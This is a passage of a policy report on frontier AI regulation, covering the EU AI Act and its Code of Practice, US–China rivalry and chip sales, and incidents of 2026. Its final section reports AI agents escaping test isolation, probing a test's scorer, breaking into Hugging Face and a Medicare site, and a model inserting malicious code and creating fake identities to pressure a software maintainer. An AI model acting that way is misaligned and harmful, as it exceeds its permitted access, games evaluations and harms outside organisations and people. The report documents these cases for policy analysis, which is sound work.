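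Democrats will still need some of those Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute, which published the piece, would welcome that. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) is more hopeful about a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

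A bill that imposes strong duties on developers without preempting state law may therefore pass the House and go no further. The president could sign a bill with weak duties and broad preemption, but it would require developers to spend less on safety than the states might have.

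## What do the EU's rules require, and what did simplification change?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress has only discussed. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine developers that don't. Between those dates, the EU passed a second law to simplify the Act, which postponed a large part of it but not these duties. People often confuse the duties with the rules that were postponed.

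The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe therefore have the same duties as European ones.

### The duties on general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The duties for every company that offers one in the EU mostly concern disclosure. Each company must keep documentation for regulators and for companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

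The heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have the EU's heavier duties but none of SB 53's. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and that the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops. California's technology department can only recommend such a change.

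Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

1. test the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
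4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The second item is the kind of substantive duty that California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. But Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much or which tests a developer has to run. Developers can turn to a separate document, the Code of Practice, for those details.

### How experts drafted the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that spent nine months writing its safety chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

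The Code became less exact during drafting. The European Commission's March draft, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for checking whether a company has kept a commitment. The drafters sharpened the reporting commitments instead and told companies not to expect such targets in the final version. The draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version, published on July 10, 2025, has ten. That drop exaggerates the softening, because the drafters merged some commitments. Losing the targets probably matters more, since a regulator can more easily prove that a company missed a number than that its testing was inadequate.

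The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for a developer to write a safety framework and examine every covered model for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer defines tiers of risk, tests the model against them, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce it before going ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

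The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. It must generally let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days for any critical incident.

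The rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk resembles the Seoul promise and has the same weakness, because each company decides which risks are acceptable. But under the EU's rules, the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

By late 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either.

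A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies, for instance by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but, like Meta, it would then have the same legal duties and more paperwork. This makes the Code much stronger than the White House commitments, which left a company with no remaining obligations if it withdrew.

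Mistral signed the Code but still had not published a safety framework in June 2026. The Code doesn't always require publication, so Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office privately. The Commission also promised that, at first, it would assume good faith and help signatories catch up if they had not carried out every commitment immediately.

### The push to simplify the Act

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He blamed complex regulation, among other causes, and cited the AI Act as one example. The Decision Magazine noted that companies including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz also warned that the Act could make Europe less competitive. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked the Commission to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and the duties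 for general-purpose models by two years. Mistral's chief executive was one of them, although Mistral signed the Code the same month.

The Commission refused at first, and the duties on general-purpose models started on schedule that August. In September, Draghi called for a pause on only the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would start once technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and member states made those deadlines fixed start dates instead. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started.

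"High-risk" and "systemic risk" mean different things. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. A model has systemic risk because of how capable it is, whatever its customers do with it. The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

The table shows the main changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus.

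| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit checks | Start on August 2, 2026 | Start on December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Start on August 2, 2027 | Start on August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Directly under the Act's high-risk rules | Under machinery law, with similar rules due by August 2, 2028 |
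| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Start on August 2, 2026 | Same date for new systems, December 2, 2026 for those already on the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
| Safety duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025 | No change |

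The Digital Omnibus weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. It did not change frontier developers' duties to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and secure their systems, or the fines for neglecting them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, is therefore nearly right to conclude that they rolled back nothing already in force.

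Two smaller changes do affect these developers. The Commission can no longer approve the Code through a formal legal act. It can only publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, so the Code will remain a voluntary way to comply. The second change increases oversight by making the AI Office the main supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also trained the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. It can inspect offices in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income on companies that defy it.

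The duties on general-purpose models survived. The Omnibus attributes the other delays to a lack of readiness among national regulators and in technical standards, but frontier developers already had the Code, and the AI Office was already in place to supervise them. Politics may also have helped, since the high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European companies, whereas the duties on the most capable models fall on a handful of developers, most of them American.

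### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that it planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientific experts until its full powers began. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

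Under the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand information from a developer, test its model, and require it to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company before anyone proves that its model was unsafe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing to answer a request or blocking an evaluation is enough.

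Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Next Web reported that it asked Anthropic for access to Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission can now legally require access, but it has a fairly small staff to use that power. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. In September it confirmed that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). It did not name them, and it sent no requests to some other developers with which it had already had close discussions.

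OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they test models in environments the models can't escape.

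In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company was yet facing a formal case, though news reports often call this an investigation.

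### The dispute over research

The Act may not cover the break-ins, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both sets of break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore doesn't apply to them. But people familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

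The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and the reference to development would mean very little if the duty covered nothing that happens before release. But the duty applies only to providers of general-purpose models, and a prototype does not yet meet the Act's definition of one. The two passages are most consistent if a company that releases a model must also have dealt with the risks of developing it. A model that the company never releases would then fall outside these duties, however dangerous it was. A company testing a model it already sells would have a weaker claim to the prototype exemption.

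This matters for coordination because developers increasingly use their best models for their own research. If the duties start only at release, a company could use a stronger model internally for months, and gain on its rivals, without the safeguards the Act requires. SB 53 is slightly better here because its confidential risk summaries cover internal use.

### What OpenAI wrote to comply

OpenAI responded to these laws with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document at the centre of the dispute over SB 53's first year. OpenAI designed it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It serves as the framework California requires and as a public summary of the one the Code requires. It is useful evidence because it can be compared with the voluntary framework OpenAI already had.

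Much of the new document repeats the Preparedness Framework. Its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons are defined almost the same way as the framework's High and Critical thresholds. For this risk, the laws seem to have made OpenAI relabel rules it already had.

The document does add some risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the Code lists harmful manipulation, so OpenAI now has to address it again. The document also defines three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the third tier if, among other abilities, it can work on its own for long periods and act so stealthily that monitoring can't reliably rule out an escape from human control.

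These additions have little substance. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory too.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It judges this itself, but promises to document its reasons and the conditions under which they might stop being valid. Every six months it will decide whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if a model's abilities have not changed much, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier one. If its yearly review finds it is not following the Code, it must write a plan to fix that.

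OpenAI writes only that it "may" ask outside experts for input, which is weaker than the Code's general expectation of independent testing. The full version sent to the AI Office might be more specific. Still, judging by the public document, the laws seem to have changed which risks OpenAI has to write about, and how often, more than what it will refuse to release.

### Effects outside Europe

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than applying the stricter rules to one. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. There is good reason to expect it with frontier models, since no company wants to pay to train a separate one for Europe. The results of a test for dangerous abilities also apply to the same model in every other country. Filters, monitoring and release dates are easier to vary, so a developer could use the filters and monitoring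 only in Europe, or launch there later.

OpenAI's framework supports both expectations. OpenAI uses the same tiers for California and the EU, so its American customers also benefit from any tests it runs for European regulators. But it promises the six-monthly checks only for models covered by the AI Act, and it makes an Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. The framework can't show how much the EU achieved by itself, because OpenAI wrote it for California too.

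Companies were already doing some of what the Code calls for. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from developers' own documents that are relevant to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. These passages don't prove that a company did everything a measure required, but they suggest that the drafters built largely on existing practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the safety chapter could shape expectations of frontier developers around the world. That may be its larger effect, because regulators elsewhere can now ask for measures that most of the big developers have already accepted.

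xAI's decision to sign the Code's safety chapter is the clearest sign that access to the European market matters. The company signed despite objecting to much of the Code, and it failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index. Its legal duties would have been the same without signing, so the signature doesn't show a change in conduct, only that a reluctant company preferred an agreed set of safety rules to making its own case to EU regulators.

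### The burden so far

So far, most large developers have had to pay for tests, reports, security and compliance staff. That costs more than publishing a framework under SB 53, but probably not enough to change who leads the market. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn, which could cost a developer far more, but it has not publicly used that power.

The EU's rules spread the burden more evenly than any of the American arrangements. Meta has to comply without having signed anything, and so does a Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently large model in Europe. In the two-developer example, equal enforcement would prevent the loss of 4 units of business that a developer suffers by building safely alone, but only within the EU. The loss would remain elsewhere unless the companies used the same safeguards there.

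Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would have done part of this work anyway, since they had safety frameworks before the duties began. The law probably adds most for companies that had done less, and for tasks that developers tend to neglect after launch, such as updating risk reports. This is hard to confirm because much of what companies send to the AI Office is confidential.

The EU kept the duties and began enforcing them on time, even though European companies asked for a two-year delay and President Trump threatened tariffs over the EU's treatment of American technology companies. But the Commission has not yet told a leading developer to hold back a finished model while its competitors continue to sell theirs, which would be a harder test of the duties.

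## How has rivalry between the United States and China shaped safety rules?

The EU can impose safety duties on a Chinese developer that sells in Europe, but neither the EU nor the United States can regulate what that developer does in China. American politicians often give this as a reason not to burden their own companies. Yet the same politicians have approved sales of advanced chips to China and opened talks with it about AI accidents.

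### Four summit declarations

The first large summit on AI took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about losing control of AI systems. But the declaration committed them to little more than research and further meetings. Ten countries and the EU made a more practical agreement at the same summit to work with developers on testing new models, but China did not join them, according to the list in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

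In Seoul in May 2024, ministers gave more specific examples of severe risks, such as a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons, or one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They also planned to agree on thresholds for such risks. China attended but did not sign their statement.

In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement did not mention catastrophes. Britain objected that it was too vague about global governance and did not deal enough with national security, so refusing to sign did not always mean caring less about safety.

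| Summit | Severe risks in the declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, including from loss of control | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, and evading human oversight | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | None | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None, only "potential security aspects" | Signed | Signed |

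*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries as supporters. Its section on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and other steps that leave room for innovation. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Aletihad (2026) reported that India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. It also quoted Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He could still sign the declaration because it imposed no rules.

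Companies at the New Delhi summit made two new voluntary commitments, to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but neither would slow a developer down. Alongside the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supplies and counter China's AI efforts, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

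Rivalry is only part of the reason the language weakened. Each host also chose its own theme. France wanted to attract investment and India wanted poorer countries to get access to AI, so both would have had reasons to talk less about disasters even if the United States and China had been on good terms.

### American policy since January 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI, but spent much of the speech criticising European regulation. He also said he suspected that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules to protect themselves from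 smaller competitors.

The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions, most of them meant to speed up development, build data centres or sell American AI abroad. It also calls for research into why models behave as they do and how to control them, government testing for dangers to national security, and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. These measures are useful, but the government and DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, and none would require a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

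Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit and dropped bias and free speech from its work. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Despite their new names, the institutes kept much of their earlier work. Both continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute started a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. The renaming therefore reflected which words had become unpopular more than it reflected what the institutes' researchers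 did. The more important limit in both countries was that developers gave access voluntarily, as they had before the renaming.

Rivalry also gave CAISI the job of testing Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, so its comparisons deserve some caution. But the gap is large, and it suggests that some Chinese developers were doing less to protect their models against jailbreaks.

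### China's rules for its own developers

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the United States published its own AI plan. The Chinese plan calls on countries to test AI systems for risks, regulate them according to how dangerous they are, and share information about threats. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. These proposals would give China more influence over international rules without putting any duties on Chinese developers.

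China's domestic rules are more demanding. Since August 2023, any company offering a public chatbot that could influence opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard for the assessment calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and theft of trade secrets. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

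A Chinese developer has to pay for tests before it can release a chatbot, which no American federal law requires. Much of this testing protects the Communist Party from criticism and does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. China's rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without an assessment. Still, the rules are evidence that China's government will slow its companies down when it cares enough about the risk.

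China has paid some attention to more severe risks, mainly in non-binding documents. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and research the risks of advanced systems. Like the White House commitments, these promises set no level of danger at which a company would have to stop. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu received poor grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which gives little reason to think they did much more than they promised.

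### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months before that, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two sides agreed to start a new AI dialogue, as The Standard reported in *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

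In Washington that September, Xi and Trump also announced that they would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'* that Xi told Trump they could work together to prevent misuse of the technology. But Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had not said which incidents would require a warning or what a warning would contain.

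The United States and China may not even have agreed on what to call AI. The White House said both sides would now call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two official statements that are otherwise almost identical, but the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

Before the two countries' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could directly reduce the cost of safety testing, since each side could adopt the other's better tests, but it would not oblige either side to run them.

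The main result from Shenzhen was a promise about military AI. Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but he also described a narrower promise covering only "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The difference matters because an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major one. Neither government has explained how the promise will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

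It is still more than the two countries had agreed to before. Human oversight depends on coordination here too, because an army that waits for a person to approve each attack may lose to one that doesn't. For now, neither side can check whether the other requires that approval.

None of the talks has led to a duty on commercial developers, and Trump does not seem to want one. After agreeing to the warning channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI had some bad elements to manage carefully (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. Xi gives up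 little by taking that position as long as the United States refuses to negotiate limits.

### Selling chips to a rival

Advanced chips are probably what Chinese developers lack most, and the United States has restricted their sale since 2022. If even a small loss of speed would be disastrous for America, it should be just as important not to speed China up. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip much more powerful than any it could sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes this relaxation as part of several months of efforts to calm relations, during which China suspended some export controls on rare earths.

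Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give Nvidia money for research. That strategy makes sense for winning a market, but it is harder to reconcile with the belief that whoever reaches some level of AI first wins everything. Trump came close to stating that belief in September when he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins".

China has not acted as if every month mattered either. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind in chipmaking. China's leaders seem willing to accept slower progress now to become independent later.

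Washington has since become stricter again. Four days before Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The H200 remained on sale with a licence.

### How much delay the American lead allows

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Whether American developers can accept a safety measure depends partly on how much of that lead it would use up.

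A fixed waiting period would shorten the American lead over China only once. If every American developer had to give the government 45 days of access before releasing a model, as Senator Warner proposed, each model would come out 45 days later than otherwise. The lead would shrink from seven months to about five and a half, but it wouldn't keep shrinking, because later models would be delayed by the same 45 days.

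A sustained slowdown in American progress would keep shrinking the country's lead over China. If American progress ran at 90 percent of its normal speed while China's stayed the same, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and last almost six years. At half speed, the lead would shrink by six months a year and be gone in 14 months.

These calculations assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which is doubtful. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If such copying matters, slowing American models would also slow Chinese ones, and the American lead would last longer than calculated. The estimate also compares released models, but the gap between the models companies use internally may be more important.

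Most of the duties that politicians have fought over since 2023, such as publishing a safety framework, hiring auditors or reporting incidents, would use up very little of a seven-month lead. The claim that rivalry leaves no room for safety is therefore much too broad, although it is a much stronger argument against slowing AI development for years.

### Is there really a race?

The best case that the race is real starts with the American lead of only seven months, which leaves little room for mistakes. An advantage in AI may also compound, especially once AI does much of the research. China has aimed since 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The technology has military uses, and a government that falls behind can't be sure of catching up. Bessent said that attackers were already using Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that an American lead was the best defence.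 Amodei has asked for more regulation than most chief executives, but when he announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead.

The case that the rivalry is overstated rests mostly on what the two governments do. The United States sells China chips, and China buys few of them. Xi's economic message in Shenzhen was mainly about using AI to improve industry, and China's AI programme sets targets for adoption, not for building superhuman systems. China can pursue adoption with models some months behind the best. If both countries mainly want a more productive economy, a short delay does either of them little harm, and neither gains from a catastrophe.

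American developers also have closer rivals than DeepSeek. Anthropic and Google can take OpenAI's customers within weeks of releasing a better model. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, slowed some of the company's development in September, he wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Congress could address that pressure without China's agreement.

The United States and China are competing for military and economic power, but the evidence that this leaves no time for safety is weak. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). This difficulty is a reason to expect slow progress on a treaty, but it is a weak argument against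 a modest domestic law.

### Did the rhetoric cause weaker rules?

Politicians now cite China to defend some decisions that had other origins. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to revoke Biden's order because they said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That passage did not mention China. Trump revoked the order a week before DeepSeek's success alarmed American investors. Newsom did not mention China among his main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. In Europe, the companies that asked for simpler rules were worried about their own competitiveness.

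The argument about competition with China doesn't always work, either. The moratorium on state AI laws that Senator Cruz supported in 2025 failed despite it, and a year later Cruz was negotiating over a duty of care, even though China was still competing.

But the rhetoric is more than an excuse. Trump cited American leadership when he declined to add guardrails in September, just after Xi had offered to cooperate on AI's risks. Nobody can know whether he would have accepted them otherwise. Concern about China also helps lawmakers who already dislike regulation persuade those who are undecided. Rivalry most likely made a strong rule harder to adopt in Washington without being the original reason to oppose one.

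### The cost a national rule leaves behind

Even a politician who wants strong rules can't apply them to every company. Suppose a Chinese developer, C, joins the two American developers in the earlier example. Each unsafe design still brings every developer an expected loss of 3.75. If all three build unsafely, each American company gets 10 − (3 × 3.75) = −1.25.

Now suppose Congress makes both American companies build safely, and C carries on as before. Each American company pays 3 for the safe design, bears an expected loss of 3.75 from C's product, and loses some amount of business, *x*, to C. It ends up with

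10 − 3 − 3.75 − *x* = 3.25 − *x*.

This is better than −1.25 whenever *x* is below 4.5. If C takes 2 units of business from each of them, they get 1.25 each, so the law helps them even though C ignores it. If C takes 6, they get −2.75 each and would have been better off without the law. The amount of business C takes therefore matters much more than whether a foreign rival exists.

Congress can reduce *x* by applying the same rules to any model sold in the United States, as the EU does in its own market. It can't do this in other countries, where C can still offer a cheaper or less restricted product, and it can't easily stop people from downloading a Chinese model whose weights are public. The American penalty for building unsafely would have to be higher than before, because a company that skipped safety could win back the business it had lost to C.

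The other loss, the 3.75 from C's unsafe design, remains even if C never sells anything in America, because a dangerous pathogen or an AI system that escapes control can still cross the border. If C also built safely, each American company would get 7, but only China's government or C can make that happen. The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed on might limit the damage from an accident, but it gives C no reason to pay for a safer design.

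## Did the incidents of 2026 make governments readier to impose costs?

Some people who work on AI safety expected governments to impose large safety costs only after a serious incident, or "warning shot". In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo asked on a forum which events might make governments and AI researchers much more worried about AI. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on evidence, which an incident would provide.

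In the two-developer example, an incident might persuade developers and politicians that *h*, a developer's expected loss from its own unsafe design, is higher than they had assumed. It could also raise *h* directly, if courts or customers make the developer pay for the damage.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. He pointed out that the COVID-19 pandemic had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The incidents of 2026 were the first good chance to see whether AI would be different.

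### The incidents and the harm they did

The best-known incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it let the company remove non-public information from the report, and it left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" because there was so much material.

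The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with public models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face also said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. It also admits that one of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July either did not know about it or did not see what it meant.

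In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute had an incident of its own less than a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. In tests from July 25 to 28, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the tests also involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action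 on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In its report, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute wrote that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

Anthropic found four more cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, but the search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026. Two leading developers and a government agency had all failed to contain the models they were testing, so the incidents are hard to blame on one careless company.

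There are no reports that anyone was hurt in these incidents, so they can show how governments respond to a near miss but not how governments would respond to a disaster.

### What governments did

The table shows the main responses and whether they forced developers to do anything.

| Government | Response | Date in 2026 | Legal force in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute changed how it runs its own tests | August 4 | None over developers |
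| European Union | The Commission asked developers about safety and security | Confirmed in September | Developers must answer, but there is no formal case yet |
| United States | Companies signed a new voluntary commitment at the White House | September 29 | None |
| Australia | The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review | November 10 | None until Parliament passes a law |
| California | The Attorney General sued OpenAI | November 16 | None until a court issues an order |

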